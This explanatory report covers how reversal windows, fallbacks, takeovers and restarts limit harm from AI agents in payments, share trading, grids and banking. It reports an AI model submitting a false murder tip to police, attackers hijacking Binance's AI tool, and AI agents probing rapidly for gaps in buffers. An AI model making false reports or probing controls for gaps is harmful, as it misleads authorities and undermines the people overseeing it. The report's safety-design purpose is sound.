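Suppose an agent orders a $400 camera from an online shop with its user's credit card, but the user wanted a different model. The first stage of the payment, authorisation, takes seconds. The shop's bank asks the bank that issued the card whether the card is valid and has enough credit left. The issuing bank then reserves the $400 without moving it, as *Card Network Processing* explains. If the user notices now, the shop can cancel the order and release the money without loss to anyone.

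At the end of the day, the shop submits the details of its sales, a step called clearing. In settlement, the issuing bank pays the shop's bank, which pays the shop. In the early 1990s, banks could already settle an electronic payment by the next day, according to a bulletin from the US bank regulator, OCC (1992). After settlement, the issuing bank bears the risk that the customer never pays the card bill.

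If the shop refuses a refund, the user can ask the issuing bank for a chargeback. The issuing bank credits the user first, then recovers the money from the shop's bank, which recovers it from the shop. Adyen's *Dispute timeframes* gives the usual limit for requesting a chargeback as 120 days from the transaction, and up to 540 in some cases, such as travel booked in advance. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence. If it loses, it gives up the sale and pays a fee, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide for merchants. If the shop has gone bankrupt, its bank bears the loss.

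That last risk makes a long window expensive. An airline that sells tickets ten months ahead can collapse while customers still have the right to dispute all their payments. Banks that serve such merchants therefore often hold back part of the merchants' income as a reserve.

### A share trade

A share trade is binding as soon as the exchange matches the two orders, but the shares and the money change hands later. In the meantime a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, which allows it to net the trades. If a broker's customers buy 10,000 shares in a company and sell 9,700 on the same day, the broker has to pay for only 300.

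Firms use the lag between trade and settlement to compare records and correct a wrong account or quantity before any shares or money move. The lag does not let a trader back out. If an agent buys the wrong share, its owner has to sell the share at the current price and bear any loss. If a broker fails before settlement, the clearing house has to complete the broker's trades. It covers any loss first from the collateral the broker deposited, then from its own funds, then from the other members' deposits.

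A longer lag exposes the clearing house to more of these losses. If its members owe a net $10 billion from each day's trading, $20 billion is outstanding when trades settle after two days, compared with $10 billion when they settle the next day. Prices also have longer to move. If daily price changes are independent and have standard deviation σ, the change over n days has standard deviation σ√n, so two days carry about 1.4 times the price risk of one. In January 2021, during a frenzy of trading in GameStop shares, the US clearing house demanded about $3 billion in collateral from the broker Robinhood. It later reduced the demand, but Robinhood stopped its customers from buying the most volatile shares.

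The United States moved from two-day to next-day settlement on 28 May 2024, and the deposits that US brokers keep at the clearing house fell by nearly a quarter soon after. The EU, the UK and Switzerland plan to follow on 11 October 2027. Next-day settlement also leaves less time for corrections. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a trade body, estimated in 2022 that European firms would have two working hours between the end of trading and the start of settlement, instead of twelve.

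### Cancelled trades

Exchanges can cancel a trade made at an obviously wrong price, but a party to the trade usually has to ask within 30 minutes. After the Flash Crash of 2010, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. They cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the price at 2:40 p.m., a cut-off they chose only after the market had closed.

Suppose a share traded at $40 at 2:40, and a dealer then bought 1,000 shares at $15 and soon sold them at $35, for an apparent profit of $20,000. Because $15 is 62.5% below $40, the exchange cancelled the purchase but let the sale stand. The dealer had therefore sold 1,000 shares it didn't own, and it lost $5,000 when it bought them back at $40. If the dealer had paid $17 instead, it would have kept its $18,000 profit.

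Many firms complained to the SEC and CFTC about how the exchanges had chosen the cut-off for cancelling trades, and the regulators' staff concluded that uncertainty about whether trades will be cancelled can make firms less willing to trade. Cancellation protects people who sold at absurd prices, but unlike a refund on a camera, it can drive away the buyers whose orders would have stopped the fall.

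The SEC approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades later in 2010. Dealers now know in advance which trades will stand, but a firm with a faulty program gets little relief. When Knight Capital's software malfunctioned in 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the firm had to keep almost everything else it had bought.

### Instant payments

An instant bank transfer arrives within seconds, at any hour, and is normally final. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer transfers that take no more than ten seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back but can't simply take it, and by then a thief will usually have moved it. Finality nearly eliminates the exposure to default that builds up while payments wait to settle, but it leaves the sender to bear the loss from a mistake.

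Regulators have restored some of the time available to stop or reverse a payment. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In Brazil, a customer who reports a fraudulent instant payment within 80 days can have the money frozen in the recipient's account, although this recovers only what is still there.

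The UK also requires banks to reimburse people tricked into transferring money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Singapore's narrower rule covers certain phishing scams, and a bank or telecoms company pays only if it failed in specific duties.

Reimbursement compensates the victim but doesn't reverse the payment, so the thief keeps the money. It still gives both banks a reason to look for fraud before a payment goes through, whereas the receiving bank previously had little to lose. But the UK rule covers only deception, so a customer has no right to reimbursement under it if an agent misreads an account number and sends the rent to a stranger.

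### How long a window has to be

A window helps only if somebody finds the error before it closes. Suppose detection times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an undetected error is equally likely to come to light in any hour, however old it is. If the average detection time is m hours, the share of errors that a window of w hours misses is

share missed = e^(−w/m)

With an average detection time of 8 hours, a 24-hour reversal window misses e^(−3), or about 5%, of errors, and a 2-hour window misses e^(−0.25), or about 78%. If better monitoring halves the average to 4 hours, the 24-hour window misses only 0.25%, but the 2-hour window still misses 61%.

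In practice, people often catch an error quickly or not for a long time. Suppose they catch 95% of errors in an average of 2 hours, and the other 5% in an average of 122 hours, or about five days. The overall average is still 8 hours, but the results differ:

| Window | Missed, exponential | Missed, with 5% slow to surface |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 78% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 37% | 6.4% |
| 24 hours | 5.0% | 4.1% |
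| 1 week | Almost none | 1.3% |

The average is therefore a poor guide to how long a window should be. A designer also needs to know which errors take longest to surface, and how long they take.

Some errors take far longer than a week to detect. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website that July, and that about two months had passed before anyone detected and reported it. If detection times were exponential with an average of 8 hours, the chance of an error staying hidden for 60 days would be about 1 in 10^78. Detection alone may have been quicker, since the two months included the time it took to report the tip. Little harm followed, because the tip had been marked as spam.

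The 120 days allowed for a card dispute would have been long enough, but a card customer also receives a statement listing what the agent bought. Nothing similar arrives after an agent fills in a web form, so a firm has to record such actions itself and have somebody read the record before the reversal window closes.

### How agents pay in late 2026

Breeden said in June 2026 that consumers had mostly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchases themselves. Payment companies are now automating that last step. On 13 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for Pro subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, called a payment token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches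 ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) stresses that every purchase requires this check. That puts a buffer before the payment, when an error is easiest to stop. The buffer may not stay there, because OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

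An agent that buys without asking each time needs a mandate, a signed digital record of what the user has authorised. Several companies have published protocols for this:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol has one mandate that records the details of the purchase and the user's consent, and another that approves a specific amount.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, issues a token that works only at one shop and for one total.
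- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify that the network has approved the agent and that it is acting for a known customer. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's analysis, says that the protocol rejects spending beyond the user's limits before the payment goes through.
- Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, keeps a tamper-resistant record linking the user's identity, the instructions and the agent's action, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

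Users can also set spending limits, restrict the kinds of shop an agent may use and require approval for some purchases, as Visa describes. A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. If it spends $70, $90, $80 and $85 at four shops, the card still works, each payment looks normal and no shop has done anything wrong, but the total is $325.

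Somebody has to count all of the agent's purchases in one place to enforce the budget. In September 2026, EMVCo, which sets technical standards for cards, published a draft proposing a shared record of what the consumer has authorised. The draft covers cumulative budgets but, according to Chargeflow, not disputes or liability.

All of these tools can prevent a wrong purchase or prove afterwards what the user wanted, but none of them returns any money. They also do little about a purchase that follows the instructions but makes no sense. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's guide, gives the example of an agent that books a flight that meets every stated preference but has a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and check in bags again.

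### Who pays when an agent buys wrongly

In the United States the answer depends on how the agent paid. The table follows Goodwin, with the last row from FBT Gibbons:

| Method of payment | The customer's position if the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|
| Debit card or consumer bank transfer | The law presumes that a customer who handed over the credentials authorised the payment |
| Consumer credit card | The payment arguably counts as authorised, but the customer can dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
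| Wire transfer or business payment order | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith |
| Stablecoin | The customer has no standard right to dispute the payment |

FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. A customer who paid by debit card probably has no claim against the bank. With a credit card, the customer can argue that the filter was not what they agreed to buy, but the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, told Global News that disputes would still depend on whether the customer intended the purchase and the merchant processed it correctly. He conceded that the approach might have to change if both did their part and "something happened in the middle".

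Visa's October 2026 rules hold the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. But the rules don't set out a new dispute procedure, so banks have to fit these cases into the old categories. Chargeflow concludes that the merchant still pays by default when a customer complains about what the agent bought. Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants and has a commercial reason to stress their exposure, but Goodwin also expects merchants to bear the loss in practice. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the payment processor Worldpay calls the question largely unresolved for anything beyond plain fraud.

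Card issuers have taken opposite positions on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Wells Fargo told its customers in November 2026 that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). American Express promised in April to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and has sent proof of what the customer wanted. Such errors could include buying the wrong item, size or colour, or buying from the wrong shop, according to Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* (2026). American Express can offer this more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues cards, runs the network and serves the merchants itself. But the promise applies "in the future", and the announcement doesn't cover what happens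 to the merchant.

The company that built the agent has the least to lose. Card rules don't make it liable for chargebacks, and under ChatGPT Wallet's terms, OpenAI neither decides nor funds refunds unless the law requires it. A New York enforcement attorney argued at an industry conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). One reason to agree is that the provider can fix a fault for every user at once, while the customer and the shop can't change the agent.

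The argument is weaker when the instructions were vague. Reed and colleagues point out that only developers know their models' limitations and only users know how the models will be used. Placing the whole burden on either would make it liable for things beyond its knowledge and control. They also describe a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was not acting as intended. Under that test, a shop that received an order for 500 cameras from one household might have to cancel it, which would give shops a reason to question strange orders before shipping.

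The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract before their agent makes it, only those that meet set limits, or none. The proposal doesn't specify who bears the cost of a chargeback. The UK government plans to consult on how payment rules should apply to agents.

### Stablecoin payments

Coinbase's x402 protocol lets a website request a stablecoin payment and an agent send it without human involvement. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The protocol suits an agent that buys small amounts of data or computing from other software. Payments settle at once, and no one has a right to a chargeback.

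Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and some can reverse a transfer. But FBT Gibbons explains that they generally act on a court order or a request from the authorities, not on a customer's complaint. An agent that switches from a card to a stablecoin to save a fee therefore gives up its user's dispute rights, possibly without the user knowing. The user's mandate should determine the payment method rather than leave the choice to the agent.

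Developers could add a reversal window to such payments, for example by holding the tokens for a day before releasing them. They would have to decide who can cancel a payment and on what evidence. Sellers would have to wait for their money or trust the buyer, so they would lose much of the benefit of instant settlement. For a payment of a few cents, a small spending limit may be the better buffer, since it caps what the user can lose without making the seller wait.

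### Actions no window can undo

A full refund returns only the money. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day, the airline can refund the fare, but the passenger may still have missed a wedding. Other people may also have acted on the mistake before it is reversed. For example, a dealer might buy shares in a mistaken trade and resell them before the exchange cancels the purchase.

Disclosed data is even harder to recover. If an agent emails a customer file to a stranger, the stranger may promise to delete it, but the sender can't verify that no copies remain. A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't replace a patient's medical history. Physical harm is equally permanent, whether an agent sends polluted water to a town or sets the wrong dose on a hospital pump, and compensation only changes who pays for it.

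Actions that can't be undone need a delay before they take effect. Gmail's "undo send" feature works this way, holding a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. This helps people because they often notice a wrong address just after they press the button. If an agent's errors take eight hours on average to come to light, a 30-second hold would catch about one in a thousand. Somebody, or an independent program, therefore needs to check an agent's messages while they are held.

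A hold is no use when waiting is dangerous, as with a drug that a patient needs immediately. The designer then has to limit which actions the agent can take. A hospital pump can block any dose above a fixed maximum, and an agent without access to medical records can't disclose them.

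## Running without the AI and restarting it

If the AI agent controlling a hospital pump fails, stopping the pump may harm the patient as much as a wrong dose would. A halt helps only if the system can safely stay stopped and someone can restart it.

Most share trading can stop safely. Some investors will be unable to sell when they need to, but the shares still exist when trading resumes. People can bear a halt in payments for a while, though shops lose sales and wages arrive late. After several days, some people can't buy food. Stopping the systems that fly an aircraft, support a patient in intensive care or balance a power grid directly causes harm.

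In such cases something has to replace the agent, though often only briefly. If a car's driving software fails on a motorway, the replacement may only have to steer to the hard shoulder. An aircraft needs a replacement until it lands. A power grid has no safe stopped state, so the replacement has to run it until the agent is working again.

The replacement can be a simpler controller, a person or a second full system. A simple controller, such as the float switch on the town's water tank, takes over at once but can do little more than follow its few rules. People can deal with unfamiliar situations, but they need time and practice. A second system can provide the full service if it shares nothing with the first, but it may cost as much as the first. Designers can combine these, for example by letting a simple controller hold conditions steady while people take over. *Principles for the secure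 integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. That is a good reason to keep them out of the simple controller.

### How long people need to take over

The best measurements of how quickly people take back control from an automated system come from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. In one analysis of 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to start steering or braking deliberately, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to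 19.79 seconds.

Drivers who take over from an automated car need time to regain control after they start to steer. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers needed 3.1 seconds on average to respond and another 3.9 to regain control. The slowest needed 21 seconds for the second stage, so a designer who plans for the average driver leaves many others too little time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes road tests in which two cars gave about half a second's warning before they left their lane, which is too little even for the average driver.

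More warning helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may think a very early takeover request is a false alarm, and they recommend predicting how long the driver will need and adding a margin. Water company staff usually have more time than a driver, but they also have to find out what the agent has done before they can correct it.

### Skill loss

Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle the hardest moments with less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

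In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, and their handling of the controls was mostly intact, but they did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. None of the 16 regularly practised this kind of navigation.

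The researchers also switched off the warning system and made instruments fail. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong when their altimeter lagged, but 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the alarm. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

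The crew of Air France flight 447 faced a similar problem over the Atlantic in 2009. After an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly manually, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The accident report, quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, listed the lack of any training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause.

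Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so their study can't show how much of the weakness automation caused. They also counted only large errors in handling the controls. *Flying the Needles* (2016) measured smaller deviations by 126 pilots and found that hand-flying skills also fade. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did, and long-haul pilots, who land less often, did worse.

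Medical studies disagree on whether doctors perform worse without AI after they have used it. A Polish study, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, followed 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. They had found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, but found one in only 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so the patients may also have changed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used such a system, and found no significant loss. The experienced doctors among them found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% afterwards. The AI had not improved their results during use, so they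 may never have come to depend on it.

The strongest evidence that AI use itself can weaken later performance comes from a randomised experiment. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. Among the 585 people in their second experiment, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the remaining problems, while the others solved 77%. The session lasted only about 15 minutes, so it can't show what years of use would do to a trained operator. But together these studies give operators good reason to practise regularly without the AI, including working out which instrument is wrong. The US aviation regulator already expects airlines to have pilots practise manual flying, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic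 surgery*.

People may also take over too late if the AI gets worse without stopping. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) analyses a chess study in which an AI adviser's advice got worse partway through. The players' performance fell sharply and only partly recovered, although the study followed them for just ten trials afterwards. A fallback therefore needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the user noticing the decline.

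### Why the same model is no fallback

Suppose an agent fails in one hour out of 100. If its fallback fails equally often but independently, both fail in the same hour once in 10,000 hours. If the fallback fails in half of the hours when the agent does, both fail once in 200 hours, which is 50 times as often. A second agent on the same model is likely to fail even more often than that when a misleading input caused the failure, because it will read the same input. If the company that runs the model has an outage, neither agent will work.

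Experiments confirm that AI systems tend to fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents on the same model. If N agents have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. For ten agents and a ρ of 0.68, that is about 1.4.

Using different models helps, but their failures still overlap. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When every program in a group came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

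Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which human programmers had independently written the same missile-defence program and made many of the same mistakes. AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of the program. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, when about 115 would be expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and changing the model doesn't fix those. Even so, voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

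These results support using several models to reduce everyday errors, but a fallback has to work in the cases where the first system has failed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, another company's model is a better fallback for an outage than for a misleading input. For misleading inputs, the last resort should be a simple controller or a person, using a separate source of information.

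### Three ways to recover a bank

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether important financial firms need better ways to recover their core systems after a cyber attack. She raised three possibilities but did not propose rules for any of them.

The first is for one bank to take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's Power Banking scheme. The National Bank of Ukraine's *NBU-Initiated Joint Banking Network POWER BANKING Has Been Created* describes how all 14 of the country's systemically important banks, and some others, prepared more than 1,000 branches for the blackouts that followed missile attacks. These branches have their own power, backup communications, extra staff and more frequent cash deliveries. During a blackout, customers of any bank can use them to withdraw cash and make payments. The network later grew to almost 2,400 branches, about half of the country's total,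 according to UNN's *Banking system works stably after enemy attack*.

Power Banking deals with power cuts, which leave each bank's records intact. After a cyber attack, a second bank might not know how much money the first bank's customers have. It would need recent copies of their balances, stored where the attacker can't reach them. A low withdrawal limit would reduce the losses from any out-of-date balances. The second bank also has to be working, and Breeden thinks authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than they have so far.

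Her second option is a completely separate fail-over, a system that takes over when the first breaks down. Keeping it separate is hard because it needs current data from the first. If the bank copies every change immediately, it also copies every corrupted record, but if it waits a day, it has to reconstruct a day of payments after a failure.

The third is to rebuild from "bare metal", which means starting with empty machines and reinstalling everything from trusted copies. This can remove an attacker hidden in the old software, but the bank has to know which copies are older than the attack, and it needs another way to serve customers during the rebuild. Rebuilding won't repair a fault in an AI model if the bank reinstalls the same model. The bank would have to use a different version or run without AI until someone fixed the fault.

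### Restarting in small steps

When a stock exchange reopens after a halt, there may be few orders waiting, so one large order could move the price a long way. Many exchanges therefore reopen with an auction. They collect orders for a few minutes, then carry out as many as possible at a single price. In this invented example, the auction price would be $94:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares traded |
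|---|---|---|---|
| $92 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| $94 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| $96 | 400 | 2,000 | 400 |

If the price falls outside a set range, some exchanges extend the auction to attract more orders.

Restarting a power grid after a total blackout, called a black start, takes much longer. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that don't, such as some hydroelectric plants. Each one powers a line to another station and a small block of customers, forming an island. Engineers add more stations and customers in turn, keeping supply and demand balanced, and join two islands only when their frequency and voltage match.

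The collapse that caused the Iberian blackout of April 2025 took less than half a minute. Spain had eight such islands running within three hours, according to Power Peak Digest. Some early attempts failed, and some lines disconnected repeatedly. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored just under 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's after about 15 and a half. A Digital Substation article on the official inquiry calls for mandatory black-start tests every three years and after any significant change to voltage controls or protection systems.

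Software circuit breakers restart a service on a smaller scale, by sending a few trial requests. All three procedures take a small step, check the result and allow for another stop:

| | Small step | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | One auction | Is the price within range? | Extend the auction |
| Grid | One more block of customers | Are frequency and voltage steady? | Disconnect the block |
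| Software | A few trial requests | Do they succeed? | Block requests again |

An AI agent should be restarted in longer steps than ordinary software, because an error such as a wrong refund may go unnoticed for days, whereas a trial request to ordinary software succeeds or fails within seconds. Staff can first let the agent suggest actions while the fallback stays in control, and compare its suggestions with what the fallback does. They can then give the agent a small share of the work, and increase that share only after enough time for most errors to appear. They should also check the agent's stored notes and unfinished tasks, since an agent that restarts with the same false information may repeat its mistake.

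### When everyone reconnects at once

Demand is often higher after an outage than before it. When power returns to a cold town, nearly every electric heater switches on at once, whereas normally some are off at any moment. The surge can overload the grid and cause another blackout.

A computer service has to deal with the work that built up during the outage as well as new requests. If all the old requests are still waiting, the time needed to catch up is

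outage × load / (capacity − load)

A service that normally runs at 80% of capacity needs four hours to recover from a one-hour outage, while one that runs at 95% needs 19 hours. Keeping spare capacity and discarding requests that nobody needs any more both shorten the recovery.

Even a service with no backlog can fail if every client returns at the same moment, as when Amazon's servers all tried to renew their connections in October 2025. If 10,000 agents each wait a random time of up to ten minutes before reconnecting, about 17 requests arrive per second instead of 10,000 at once. The service should also limit how many requests it accepts per second, because some agents may ignore the delay.

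### A checklist for an AI-run service

- Write down the safe stopped state of each function and how long the function can stay in it. If it has none, name what takes over.
- List everything the fallback shares with the agent, including the model, its provider, power, networks, sensors and login credentials.
- Time some unannounced takeovers, and plan for the slowest.
- Have staff run the service without the AI regularly, and include faults they have not seen before.
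- Keep clean copies of software and data out of the agent's reach, and practise rebuilding from them.
- Restart in small steps, with a check after each and a named person who can stop the process.
- Spread reconnections over time and limit how many the service accepts.
- Test the fallback and the restart again after every major change, including a change of model.

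## Testing buffers against actors who adapt

A company can test a fallback by cutting off its AI agent without warning. This shows whether staff can cope with an accident, but not with a strategic actor, meaning a person, organisation or AI agent that knows of a buffer and changes its behaviour because of it. A thief, for example, may wait until the engineers are on holiday, when a lightning strike is no more likely than usual.

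### Average loss and worst loss

Suppose a buffer covers every state of a system except one. A failure costs 1 unit in the covered states and 1,000 in the uncovered one. If an accident has a probability of 0.001 of hitting the uncovered state, the average accident costs

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 2

An adversary who knows about the gap will choose it every time, so each attack costs 1,000.

Cutting the ordinary loss from 1 to 0.1 lowers the average loss per accident to 1.1, while cutting the loss in the uncovered state from 1,000 to 200 lowers the average only to 1.2. A designer who considers only accidents would therefore cut the ordinary loss, but an adversary could still do 1,000 units of damage. Even if only one failure in 500 is deliberate, adversaries do about as much damage as all the accidents together.

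An adversary still has to find the gap. If each random attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, 5,000 attempts have a more than 99% chance. A person making one attempt an hour would take about seven months to make that many, while an AI agent making one a second would take less than an hour and a half. A rate limit should therefore count failed attempts as well as successful actions.

### Rushing, splitting and false alarms

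People and organisations have got around buffers in four main ways. They act before a threshold takes effect, split their activity to stay below it, set off the buffer on purpose, or time their actions for when correction is slowest.

In March 2020, investors in US money market funds rushed to take their money out before the funds could restrict withdrawals. These funds hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw cash quickly. Under a 2014 SEC rule, some of them could suspend withdrawals or charge a fee once the assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total. The rule was meant to discourage runs. But four Federal Reserve economists, Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou, found that investors withdrew faster from funds that were closer to 30%, for much the same reason as the magnet effect in share trading. The pandemic alone can't explain this, because it hit all the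 funds in the same weeks, though investors may also have had other reasons to worry about the funds nearest the threshold. In 2023 the SEC abolished this power to suspend withdrawals.

Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, split his cash withdrawals to avoid a rule that requires US banks to report those of more than $10,000. According to his 2015 indictment, he had been withdrawing $50,000 at a time until his bank asked him about it. He then took out $952,000 in at least 106 withdrawals, each below the threshold. The pattern attracted investigators, and he pleaded guilty to evading the rule.

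In August 2023, people in north-western Poland deliberately broadcast a railway's radio signal for an emergency stop, and about 20 trains stopped. Nobody was hurt, and services resumed within hours. Because stopping is the safe state for a train, the system made it easy to order a stop, and therefore easy to disrupt the railway. Any buffer that stops a system quickly has this weakness to some degree. Limiting the trigger to a few people may make the stop come too late in a real emergency.

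### Bangladesh Bank, February 2016

The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank chose the moment when correction was slowest. On the evening of Thursday 4 February 2016, they began sending 35 orders to move $951 million out of the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Some of the money was to go to a bank in Manila. The Daily Star's *The billion-dollar hit job* describes how weekends and a holiday then fell in the three countries:

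| February 2016 | Bangladesh | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 | Weekend | Open | Open |
| Saturday 6 | Weekend | Weekend | Weekend |
| Sunday 7 | Open | Weekend | Weekend |
| Monday 8 | Open | Open | Chinese New Year |
| Tuesday 9 | Open | Open | Open |

The three were not all open on the same day until Tuesday. Bangladesh Bank's staff tried to reach New York by email, fax and phone on Saturday but found it closed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Faulty printer and software led to theft of US$81 million*.

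Most of the money was still recoverable at that point. By Friday evening, $81 million had arrived in Manila and the thieves had withdrawn $22.7 million of it. The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* recounts that the rest stayed in the bank over the long weekend. Bangladesh Bank asked the Manila bank to freeze the accounts late on Monday, during the holiday. Nearly $58 million left the accounts the next morning. The Manila bank said its staff didn't read the requests until that evening because they were wrongly formatted and not marked urgent. By then, $68,305 remained in the accounts.

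The reversal window lasted four calendar days, but the people needed for a reversal were almost never all at work at the same time. A designer should therefore measure a window by the hours in which those people can act, calculated for the worst week of the year.

The New York Fed's checks still stopped most of the theft. The Fed first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked required information, according to *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016). The thieves corrected and resent them the same day. The Fed then blocked 30 and approved five, worth $101 million. One of those five, for $20 million, was returned because the thieves had misspelled the recipient's name.

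The thieves therefore got less than 9% of what they had tried to take. But the Fed had stopped the 30 orders to check them for compliance with economic sanctions, and only later judged them potentially fraudulent. Better-prepared thieves might have avoided that check. The first rejection also helped the actual thieves by giving them a chance to correct their mistakes. After such a rejection, a bank could hold all further orders from the same account until it has spoken to the customer.

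### Binance, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account. The attackers spent five months gaining access to employees' computers, then used one of Binance's AI tools to help take control of systems that managed its funds. Once the theft began, they emptied the company's online holdings of one currency within four minutes. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied involvement.

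Binance had found the first infected computer in June and replaced it, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the funds. Replacing the broken part after an accident usually restores a system to its earlier condition, but after this replacement Binance faced a better-informed opponent than before.

Attackers have long infected employees' computers, but hijacked AI tools are a newer problem for designers. An attacker who takes control of an AI tool gets all of its permissions, including any access it has to the buffers.

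Four minutes is also usually too little time for people to intervene. If an independent system had capped withdrawals at $100 million an hour, stealing $6.3 billion would have taken 63 hours. This cap would delay honest customers when many tried to withdraw money at once, and it would be useless if the attackers could raise it from the computers they already controlled.

Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that, after the theft, the attackers made thousands of apparently automated transactions to hide where the money had come from. The FBI published a list of the addresses involved and asked companies to block money that came from them, even indirectly. Although the attackers had split the money up, companies and investigators tracked it as a whole, and by 3 November they had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

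### Coordinated changes in electricity demand

Reserves planned for accidents rely on failures being mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 home batteries each have a 1% chance of switching on by mistake in a given hour. If the mistakes are independent, about ten batteries will switch on in that hour, and the chance that all 1,000 do is effectively zero. But if one company controls all the batteries remotely, an intruder in its systems could switch them on together.

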